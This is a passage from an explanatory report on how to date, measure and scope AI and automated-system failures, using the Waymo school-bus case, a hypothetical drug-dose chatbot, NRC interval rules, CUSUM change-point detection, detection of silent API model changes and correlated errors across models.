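Whether a later failure continues an earlier one depends on what the two must have in common. If it is the behaviour, each time a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after 17 November was part of the old failure. NHTSA took roughly this view in its investigation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the subject as how Waymo's system performs "around stopped school buses", without limiting it to one cause.

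If the cause has to stay the same, each case needs its own investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published early findings on a case from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The recalled software had a different fault, and correcting it would not have prevented this, so the January case was a new failure when judged by cause.

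Cars may have been acting on wrong answers from assistants before November too, without anyone separating those cases from the more common ones. Waymo linked only 12 citations up to 14 November to the recalled behaviour, while Austin alone counted 19 violations up to the same day. Some of that gap may come from how each side counted, but it suggests the cars were passing buses for more than one reason even before the fix.

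The recalled failure lasted eight weeks, from 22 September to 17 November, if judged by its cause. It lasted at least 16 weeks if judged by behaviour, because the NTSB also mentions a violation on 14 January.

Engineers need to know the cause of a failure because it determines what they have to repair, but a parent waiting at a bus stop has more reason to care about the behaviour. Relying on cause alone is also difficult in practice, because often only the company can establish it, and that may take weeks. It therefore seems sensible to treat a repeat as the same failure until somebody shows that it had a different cause. Otherwise a company could release an update, declare the failure over, and count the next complaint as a new one.

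Any end date based on removing the cause is provisional, because the same cause may turn up again in a later model. Suppose the drug-dose developer releases a new model in August, and it gives the same wrong dose because it learned from the same faulty document. Withdrawing the old model on 1 July took its weights out of service but left the root cause in place. Removing the document would have prevented both failures.

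### What a waiting period would rest on

Public health authorities face a similar problem with outbreaks. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, normally counted from the last patient's second negative test or burial. This is twice the longest usual incubation period of 21 days, to allow for cases that nobody noticed. Because people catch Ebola from one another, that long without a new case means the chain of infection has very probably broken.

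An outbreak can meet the rule for being over while the virus persists. In 2021 Ebola reappeared in Guinea, and genetic sequencing tied it closely to the epidemic that had ended there about five years earlier. Most likely, a survivor had carried the virus all that time. Health authorities still counted this as a new outbreak because the old one had met the rule.

A flaw in a model is more like a contaminated well than a contagious disease. One wrong answer does not normally cause the next, and a period without failures does not remove the flaw. Nor can an AI failure be declared over after two incubation periods, as a disease outbreak can, because a flaw can stay dormant until somebody supplies its trigger.

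A waiting period for a model would therefore have to be measured by use instead of days. In 42 days the large drug-dose chatbot holds 84 million conversations and, at its original rate, would give about 420 wrong doses. If somebody were checking the answers, 42 days without one would be strong evidence of a fix. The small developer, with 2,000 conversations a day, would expect 0.42 wrong doses in that time and would have a 66% chance of seeing none even if it had fixed nothing.

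To show that a failure is over, a period of use without it must also include the conditions that trigger it. Waymo has had no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road. Counting how many times its cars met a stopped school bus would be a better way to judge the fix than counting months.

Somebody also has to be able to notice a failure. Austin is well equipped to do so, since all 519 of its school buses have cameras that record illegal passing, according to School Transportation News. The drug-dose developer relied on complaints, and none reached it for 50 days. Under a rule that a failure is over after 42 days without a complaint, this one would have counted as over by 12 April, eight days before the developer first heard of the problem.

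Finally, the count should start again whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the surrounding software in a way that could affect the behaviour. For a product that changes every week, a long waiting period might never finish. The developer would then have to repeat its tests on each new version, or accept a shorter wait and less certainty.

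## How can the start and end be dated from tests and logs?

A developer seldom sees a flaw enter its system, so it has to date the flaw later from its tests and records. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot every 60 days by asking for the overdraft fee. The chatbot gives the right fee on day 0 and the wrong one on day 60. If it gave everyone the wrong fee once the flaw appeared, the failure began between the two tests.

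With no other information, every day in that 60-day interval is equally likely. The best single estimate is the midpoint, day 30, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 60/√12, or about 17 days. The true date has a 90% chance of lying between day 3 and day 57, so a record should give the whole interval as well as the midpoint. Testing every 10 days would cut the standard deviation to about 3 days.

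### The nuclear regulator's T/2 rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same problem with standby equipment, such as an emergency pump that breaks unnoticed between tests. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC's handbook for its analysts, gives a "T/2 rule" for cases where they cannot tell when the pump broke. They assume that it was out of order for half the time between its last success and its failure or the discovery of the fault, and they add the repair time. If the bank corrected its chatbot on day 65, the rule would give a duration of 35 days, which is half of the 60 days between tests plus 5 days for the repair.

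Analysts may halve the interval only if they have a reasonable idea of what went wrong, usually a gradual process such as corrosion, and no strong evidence ties the failure to the last successful use. If the cause is unknown, they count the whole interval, which would give the bank 65 days. They also count the whole interval if the damage probably happened at the end of the last test, for example because a worker made a mistake while shutting the pump down.

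The rule is meant for equipment that would have failed whenever anyone needed it. The NRC tells analysts not to halve the interval for a latent condition that only makes failure more likely. The drug-dose flaw is much closer to such a condition, since only one in every 200,000 conversations contains a wrong dose.

Software also changes mostly when somebody updates it, not through corrosion, and the developer's release records show the dates. If the bank updated its chatbot only on days 12 and 45, one of those updates probably introduced the wrong fee, and the midpoint is off by at least 15 days whichever it was. Release records can also be misleading, because a failure can begin without any change to the chatbot. For example, the bank might have raised its fee on day 20 and left the old figure in the prompt.

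For a design fault present since construction, the NRC usually counts no more than one year and has analysts note the longer period separately. Such a cap may suit a calculation of yearly risk, but a developer that wants to warn everyone who received bad advice needs the full period.

### Why a clean test is weak evidence

Interval dating works only if the last clean test would have caught the flaw. If a flaw shows in a fraction p of conversations, and conversations fail independently, the chance that n random test conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the drug-dose flaw, p is 1 in 200,000, so a test of 10,000 random prompts would miss it 95% of the time.

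A developer that ran this test every 60 days would need about 20 tests on average to see a wrong dose, which would take more than three years. If the developer then assumed the flaw had appeared since the previous test, its estimated start date could be years too late.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs n random prompts, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, n is very close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the drug-dose flaw, that is about 600,000 prompts.

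The same formula applies to the end of a failure. The developer's new prompt was meant to cut the rate to 1 in 2 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, the developer would need about 6 million checked conversations without a failure. If one of them contained a wrong dose, the developer would need about 9.5 million. The large developer has 6 million conversations in three days, but the small one, with 2,000 a day, would need more than eight years to collect that many.

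Reviewers or grading software also have to check the outputs. If they recognise only 80% of wrong doses, the number of outputs needed rises from 6 million to 7.5 million. A run with no wrong doses found, however long, only puts an upper limit on the rate, so it can't show that the flaw has gone.

### What targeted tests change

A developer that knows roughly what triggers the flaw needs far fewer tests. In the version of the drug-dose flaw where the drug comes up in 1 conversation in 2,000 and the model gets 1 in 100 of those doses wrong, a test that asks only about the drug fails 2,000 times as often as a test on random conversations.

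| Test | Failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, original prompt | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Random conversations, new prompt | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |
| Questions about the drug, original prompt | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Questions about the drug, new prompt | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The last two rows hold only if the test questions resemble those that users ask. If the wrong dose appears only with one unusual phrasing, 3,000 questions in ordinary wording will not produce it, whether or not the flaw is present.

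Researchers have been looking for ways to measure rare failures with less testing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies one such method, importance sampling, to a model's possible answers to a fixed prompt. The tester samples from an altered distribution that makes failures more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. If a particular wrong answer is 50 times as likely under the altered distribution, each occurrence counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate can become very unstable if the altered distribution gives too little probability to some of the ways the real model fails.

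Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and change how they sample from it. They periodically pause to compare partly written answers, then put more of the sampling budget into those that seem to be heading for a failure. They identify these from the model's internal activity, so an outsider who sees only the finished answers could not use the method.

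Searching for inputs that cause a failure is a riskier way to show that the failure has ended. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest failures, one such method often finds no trigger, and its estimate of the failure rate drops to zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for a successful fix.

### Replaying a known trigger on old versions

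Once a developer has an example of the failure, it can look for the first version that produces it. This requires an archive of old versions, including the weights, the standing prompt and the serving software. The search could go as follows:

1. Save the whole conversation that led to the failure, along with settings such as how much randomness the model uses.
2. Run it many times on a version known to be flawed, to estimate how often it fails.
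3. Use that rate to choose the number of repeats. If the model fails 1 time in 100, 460 repeats leave about a 1% chance of missing the flaw.
4. Test the version halfway through the archive. If it fails, look at earlier versions, and if it comes out clean, look at later ones.
5. Keep halving until a clean version and a flawed one are next to each other.

With 64 versions, repeatedly halving the range takes six rounds and at most 2,760 runs, compared with 29,440 for testing every version. It gives the release date of a particular version, which is usually more precise than an interval between tests. But halving works only if the flaw appeared once and stayed. It could fail on a bug like Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, which a workaround hid for months. That bug was also in the serving software, so replaying the prompts on archived weights alone would not have reproduced it.

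Some developers may prefer to compare each new version with the last before anyone complains. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes doing this with one set of test requests that stays the same across updates and a fresh set that reflects changes in use. It measures the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The comparison shows which requests to inspect, but a high share does not mean that the update is bad.

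The measure would miss the drug-dose flaw if both versions answered the question and only the number changed, so *RADE* recommends also scoring the answers for correctness.

Replay can also isolate one part of a version. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran broader tests than it had used before. On one test, the instruction to keep answers short lowered performance by 3%. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no decline, so passing those tests did not prove that the prompt was harmless. The company also had newer and older models review the code changes that had caused the separate problem with deleted reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

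### Searching the logs backwards

Replay tests show when a flaw became able to cause harm, but the developer has to search its logs to learn when the flaw first led the model to give somebody a wrong answer.

On 20 April the drug-dose developer has about 100 million conversations from 50 days of use to search. It can start with the complaint, search for the drug's name and common misspellings, and keep the answers that contain a dose. If the drug comes up in 1 conversation in 2,000, this leaves about 50,000 conversations for pharmacists or grading software to check. Around 500 should contain a wrong dose, and the earliest of them gives the date of the first known failure.

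A developer working backwards also needs to know when to stop. By the rule of three, a stretch without failures is good evidence only if it is long enough for about three failures to have been expected. At 10 wrong doses a day, that takes just over seven hours. The small developer would need 300 days, but on 20 April its logs would go back only 50.

Deleted logs cause a different error by making a failure seem to start later than it did. If the large developer kept conversations for only 30 days, its search on 20 April would find wrong answers as far back as 21 March, the first day still on record. Failures on that first day suggest an earlier start, so the developer should write "on or before 21 March".

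Developers can search logs for failures before anyone complains. Sidhu and colleagues describe safety monitors that periodically review stored logs and can find kinds of failure that real-time filters miss. They also warn that companies deploying a model may be unable to monitor some of the context users supply. If a log contains the model's answer but not the document the user pasted in, developers may be able to date the failure but not reproduce it.

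### Finding the date of a change in noisy data

Often no single log entry proves that something is wrong, but complaints or errors become more common. Change-point detection estimates when such a shift happened. One standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to study how models reason, gives the usual form:

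- For each new observation x, calculate Z = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀(x) is the probability of x in normal conditions and f₁(x) is its probability after the change.
- Add Z to the running total S, which starts at zero. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- Raise an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold, h.

Suppose a chatbot averages two complaints a day about wrong doses, and the developer wants to know if that average doubles to four. If complaints arrive independently, Z is 0.69 times the number of complaints that day, minus 2. The developer sets h at 4.

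| Day | Complaints | Z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.77 | 3.09 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.47 | 4.56 |

The alarm comes on day 9, but the change probably came earlier. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) gives the standard way to date it, which is to go back to the last reset. The last reset was on day 4, so the estimated start is day 5.

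Without the resets, long quiet periods would build up a large negative total, which complaints would have to cancel out before they could raise an alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, explains this and adds that Z must be negative on average before the change. If it averages zero, the total can drift over the threshold even though nothing has changed. In the example, Z averages −0.61 before the change and 0.77 after it.

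Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. With h at 4, false alarms come at least 55 days apart on average, and the method takes roughly five days to detect a real doubling. With h at 6, the average gap between false alarms is more than 400 days, and detection takes about eight days.

CUSUM finds the date when the data changed, which may not be when the flaw began. If applied to complaints about Claude in August 2025, it would probably have given 29 August, when the routing error spread, instead of 5 August, when the error began. CUSUM also needs a normal period for comparison, which the drug-dose chatbot never had because its flaw was there from the first day.

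If a flaw arose in training, the comparison can use copies of the model that the developer saved along the way. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM and a related method to find when in training a model starts to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. Some sets of sentences showed no clear change, and the study classified the good and bad sentences in those sets as always together or always apart. The developer of a drug-dose model could track the probability of the wrong dose in the same way if it had kept enough copies.

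### Detecting a silent change from outside

Companies that build products on someone else's model usually have no access to its weights or release records, and they may not know that the provider has changed it. Several recent methods check for such changes by repeatedly sending the model the same short requests.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that some providers return for each candidate piece of text. They send the letter "x", ask for one piece of text in reply, and compare the average log probabilities over time. These fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

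They checked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those suspected changes involved models with openly available weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so the actual number of changes is unknown. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the probabilities needed for the checks.

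*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, from some of the same researchers, that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at the lowest randomness setting. A tiny change to the model tends to make one word clearly more likely, and the other disappears from the replies.

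The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This is good evidence that the method can find real changes, although nobody has confirmed most of the others.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) takes a similar approach with a tool, Stability Monitor, that regularly compares samples of a model's output and combines the evidence of a change over successive checks. The paper reports large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model.

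Frequent checks like these could narrow the possible dates of a change from a two-month range to about a day. They would not show whether the change did any harm, and a change in the provider's hardware might trigger them as easily as new weights. If outsiders had been able to run them on the drug-dose chatbot, they might have noticed the new prompt on 1 May. They would have detected no change on 1 March, because there was no earlier version to compare against.

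### How often monitoring misses a failure

Two studies of incident records suggest that automated monitoring misses many AI failures, though their samples are very different. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite, covers incidents from Microsoft's internal database between June 2020 and February 2024. It includes incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved and that either belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. The researchers compared these hundreds of thousands of incidents with an equal number from other cloud services.

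People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of other incidents. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Part of the gap may be due to how new the services were, as 45.9% of them were still in development or preview.

Most of these incidents probably did not involve wrong answers. In a smaller set of severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters. The rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments, which software can generally detect more easily. People may therefore have to report a larger share of flaws like the wrong drug dose.

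A smaller Microsoft study fits this explanation. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 incidents from April to June 2025 that Microsoft had rated severity 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4. Monitoring detected about 74% of them automatically. But about 74% of the incidents also involved a standard server error code, which software can easily count but which a fluent answer with the wrong dose does not produce.

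Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, looked at public cases instead and found that 19 of 36 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert went off and somebody discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The cases came from court documents, regulators, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. The figures exclude 14 composite cases that Bajaj wrote based on anonymised company failures.

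The 53% is a weak guide to AI failures in general. The 36 cases were not a random sample, since courts and regulators mostly see severe cases, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. Bajaj decided which failures were silent. A second engineer checked 20 cases and agreed on the type of failure in all of them, but did not check whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without those five, 14 of 31 cases, or 45%, were silent.

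Both studies also leave out failures that nobody has found. A flaw that has been giving wrong answers unnoticed for two years has no detection time yet, so it cannot raise the median, which was 72 hours in Bajaj's public cases. The drug-dose developer's 50 days may therefore be less unusual than that median suggests.

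## How far does one flaw reach?

The drug-dose chatbot gave about 671 wrong answers and injured about 13 people, but neither figure measures how many people the flaw could have affected. That depends on how many people used the chatbot, what they asked, and where else the same model was running.

### Four ways to count the people affected

| Group | Who belongs to it | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
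| Could have met the flaw | Everyone who used the chatbot while it had the flaw | Unknown, but they held 244 million conversations |
| Met it | Everyone who received a wrong dose | About 671, if nobody received one twice |
| Relied on it | Everyone who acted on a wrong dose | Between 13 and 671 |
| Suffered harm | Everyone whom a wrong dose injured | About 13 |

If each user held one conversation a day for 122 days, 2 million people could have encountered the flaw, or about 14 million if each held one a week. Knowing the trigger makes the group much smaller. If the drug comes up in 1 conversation in 2,000, only 122,000 conversations could have produced the wrong dose, and a developer sending out a warning should start with the people who held them.

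The number of people who relied on the answer is the hardest to estimate. In the example, 1 wrong answer in 50 injures someone. That could happen if 1 reader in 5 followed the advice and it injured 1 in 10 of them, which would mean 134 people relied on it. The number of injuries would be the same if half the readers followed the advice and it injured 1 in 25 of them, but then 336 people would have relied on it.

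Each group contains the next only if people ask on their own behalf. If a father relies on a chatbot and gives his daughter the wrong dose, she falls ill, though she may never have used the chatbot.

A newspaper could accurately report that 14 million people used a chatbot with a dangerous flaw, that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to 671 people, or that its advice injured 13. The largest number is about a million times the smallest.

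A flaw that affects a small share of messages can affect a much larger share of users, because each user sends many messages. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 16% of requests to one model even in its worst hour, yet it reached about 30% of Claude Code users. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one bad one. In fact, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which concentrated the errors among fewer users.

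### How a flaw spreads

A flaw in a model's weights is present in every product that runs on them. Suppose the drug-dose developer also rents its model to two other companies, which each write their own standing prompt, and the model gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 100 answers about the drug.

| Product | Conversations a day | Share about the drug | Wrong doses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's chatbot | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
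| A pharmacy's app | 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| A travel agency's assistant | 500,000 | None, because its prompt rules out medical questions | 0 |

The pharmacy gets 1% as much traffic as the chatbot but gives just as many wrong doses. The travel agency gives none, but only because of its prompt. If the agency later started advising travellers on their medicines, wrong doses would appear even though nobody had changed the model.

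A flaw outside the weights can affect some products that use a model but not others, and it can affect several models at once. The three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but Anthropic found no effect on customers who used its models directly through the API. One of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, affected three models, including Opus 4.7, which came out the same day, so switching to the new model would not have avoided it. Each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

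A flaw may also pass to models that other people derive from the original. A customer who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further for a particular job, starts with the flaw in the weights. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing one's answers, passes on only what those answers contain or reflect. A set of 100,000 answers on general subjects would include an average of 0.5 wrong doses, so the new model might well not inherit the flaw, whereas the same number of answers about this one drug would include about 1,000 wrong doses.

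There is some evidence that descendants share weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured how widely the same attacks work across a group of models. It found growing signs of common vulnerabilities among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and among community models trained on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. These are weaknesses to deliberate attack, so they are only indirect evidence that descendants share factual errors. Whether a descendant has the same flaw or a new one is a separate question, but its users get the wrong dose either way.

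A flaw's reach is hardest to estimate for downloaded copies of a model. A download may be a student's experiment or the basis of a hospital's advice line, so the number of downloads is a poor guide to how many people could encounter the flaw.

### Who can see what

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, the training data and the traffic on its own servers | What users did with an answer, or anything about downloaded copies |
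| Company with a product built on the model | Its own prompt and its customers' conversations | The same failure in other companies' products |
| User | The answer, and whether they followed it | That the answer is wrong, or that others received it |
| Doctor or poison centre | The injury | The chatbot's part in it, unless the patient mentions it |

The developer is best placed to estimate how many people could have encountered the flaw, while the doctor is best placed to say how many it harmed. Connecting the two figures requires matching patients to conversations, which privacy rules and contracts may forbid. Sidhu and colleagues say that cloud providers and partner companies also hold part of the evidence, and conclude that several parties must monitor for incidents to detect them comprehensively.

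Other industries collect reports from many kinds of people for this reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of pesticides, where reports come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. It also cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which estimated that 91% were being reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. An AI scheme built this way would collect more complete information, but its staff would have to match up overlapping reports.

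### A workable rule from finance

The EU's DORA requires firms to give a number of affected clients even when nobody has complete information. Article 1 of the European Commission's detailed rules counts all clients that could not use the service during the incident or "that were adversely impacted by the incident". It also counts third parties if the client's contract explicitly names them as beneficiaries of the service. If a firm cannot determine the actual number, it must estimate it using data from "comparable reference periods".

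Suppose a bank's chatbot, used by 400,000 customers, quotes the wrong overdraft fee for a month, and the bank has already deleted the conversations. In a similar month, 3% of these customers asked about the fee, so the bank estimates that 12,000 received the wrong figure. DORA's threshold for clients is more than 10% of those using the service or more than 100,000 people. The bank's estimate is below both limits, but it would have exceeded both if it had included all 400,000 customers who could have asked about the fee.

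The rule doesn't define "adversely impacted". A customer who read the wrong fee but never went overdrawn has arguably lost nothing, in which case 12,000 is too high. To find out how many customers acted on the answer, the bank would have to look at accounts or ask a sample of customers, because past traffic only shows how many people ask a question.

The developer of the drug-dose chatbot could get a usable estimate of how many people received a wrong dose by multiplying the number of conversations in a comparable period by a measured failure rate. The daughter in the earlier example would not count under DORA's wording, though, unless a contract named her.

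### When copies fail together

Engineers who design safety systems often install several copies of a component so that if one fails, another can take over. This works poorly if the copies all fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that such a failure requires a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that lets the cause affect several components. In software, the shared cause is a defect together with a trigger, and the coupling mechanism may be shared code or a shared source of input.

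The beta-factor model is one of the oldest ways to calculate the effect. If a component fails with probability Q, a share β (beta) of that probability comes from failures that hit every copy at once, and the remaining (1 − β)Q comes from failures of that component alone.

Suppose a clinic asks two copies of a model every question about a dose, and a pharmacist checks the answer whenever the copies disagree. Each copy is wrong once in 1,000 questions. The worst case is that both give the same wrong answer, so nobody checks it. The probability that both are wrong is βQ + ((1 − β)Q)², where Q is each copy's error rate and β is the fraction of its errors that come from a cause shared by both copies.

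| β | Chance that both copies are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a beta of 0.05 makes a double failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if the copies failed independently, and at a beta of 1 the second copy adds no protection.

Two copies of the same weights have the same defects. If they receive exactly the same input, with randomness set to its minimum, almost any question that one gets wrong, the other will get wrong too, so beta is close to 1. Beta is lower in ordinary use because prompts, hardware and users' wording differ, and because outputs are partly random. If an unusual phrasing always produces the wrong dose, both of the clinic's copies will give it. If the model instead errs at random in 1 of every 100 answers about the drug, the second copy will be right 99 times out of 100 when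 the first is wrong, even though it has the same flaw.

Shorthill and colleagues analyzed a comparable case, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system with eight processors that run the same software. The processors are in four pairs, each with its own sensors. The researchers estimated beta at 0.43 for software failures that affect all eight processors and 0.57 for those that affect only one pair. Almost every software failure would disable at least two processors, but fewer than half would disable all of them. For hardware, the figures were 0.045 and 0.123. Records of real software failures of this kind are scarce, so all these figures come from a scoring sheet for the system's design, and they illustrate the reasoning better than they predict a rate.

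Beta describes failures that happen together, but a flaw can also reach many people at different times. The drug-dose chatbot's users encountered the same flaw one at a time over four months.

### Models built by different companies

Replacing one of the clinic's copies with another company's model should lower beta, though perhaps by less than the clinic hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group of models, compared with 13% expected by chance. In the smaller group, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

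Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points on one set and 2 on the other. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, so outsiders may not know which models are related.

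The comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A few answers are also marked wrong when they are right: *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models failed, and traced some of the near-unanimous answers to mistakes in the test. Such mistakes explain some of the most striking cases, but probably not an average of 42%.

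Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), an experiment with AI agents in financial markets, found that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That forecasting result is weaker than it looks, because any two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common.

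Shared errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With independent rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and a good model should rank unsuitable applicants low, so the gap does not measure error alone.

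Programs written independently can share flaws, including programs written by AI. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote software for the same missile-defence task, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial check. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes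 through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of that 387. Without it, the single-program average is about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers construct text, then picked groups of five that differed most. These groups, answering by majority vote, gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models differ so little.

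The wrong dose may reach people who have never used the developer's model. If it came from a widely copied web page, rival companies' models may have learned it too, and a patient who checked the answer with a second chatbot could get the same dose. Withdrawing the first model on 1 July would not protect the rivals' users.

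## When do two failures come from the same flaw?

A rival's chatbot that learned the wrong dose from the same web page gives the same bad advice, but it isn't obvious that the two companies share one flaw. The question also comes up within a single product. Suppose the drug-dose developer receives four complaints in late April:

- A user asked in English about the drug and got ten times the right dose.
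- A user asked in Spanish about the same drug and got the same wrong dose.
- A user asked in English about a second drug and got ten times the right dose of that one.
- A user pasted in a leaflet with a misprint, and the chatbot repeated the leaflet's figure, which was ten times the right dose of the first drug.

Engineers later find a web page in the training data with the decimal point misplaced in the doses of both drugs. The developer could have between one and four flaws, depending on what makes two failures count as the same flaw.

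### Five tests of sameness

| Test | How it groups the complaints | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Same symptom | English, Spanish and leaflet together; second drug separate | 2 |
| Same trigger | English and Spanish together or apart; the others separate | 3 or 4 |
| Same internal mechanism | Unknown | Unknown |
| Same origin in training | English, Spanish and second drug together; leaflet separate | 2 |
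| Same fix | Depends on the fix | 1 to 4 |

A support agent can group failures by symptom from the complaints alone. But this puts the leaflet complaint with two failures that have a different cause, and it separates the two drugs' dose errors, which have the same cause.

Grouping by trigger depends on how broadly somebody describes the trigger. "Any question about this drug" covers the English and Spanish complaints, while "a question in English about this drug" covers only one of them. If the model gives the wrong dose equally often when tested in both languages, the language is probably not part of the trigger.

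An engineer might prefer to ask whether the same internal calculations produced both failures, but that is hard to establish. When researchers repeated the search for hallucination neurons, they found partly different sets each time, so two engineers could disagree about the same pair of failures. The answer also depends on how much detail the description of the calculations includes. If the description is coarse enough, every wrong dose arises in the same way, because the model gives a wrong number some probability and then happens to select it. In fine detail, probably no two conversations involve the same calculations.

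A shared origin in training explains why the model got both drugs wrong, but a flaw may have many origins. If 40 other websites copied the faulty page, removing the original would leave the flaw in place. Grouping failures by origin would also count the rival's wrong dose as part of the same flaw, although neither company can repair the other's model.

Some schemes combine several tests. McGregor and colleagues define a "variant" in the AI Incident Database as sharing its causes and AI system with a known incident and producing similar harm. By contrast, the test in an EU rule on recurring incidents is the "same apparent root cause".

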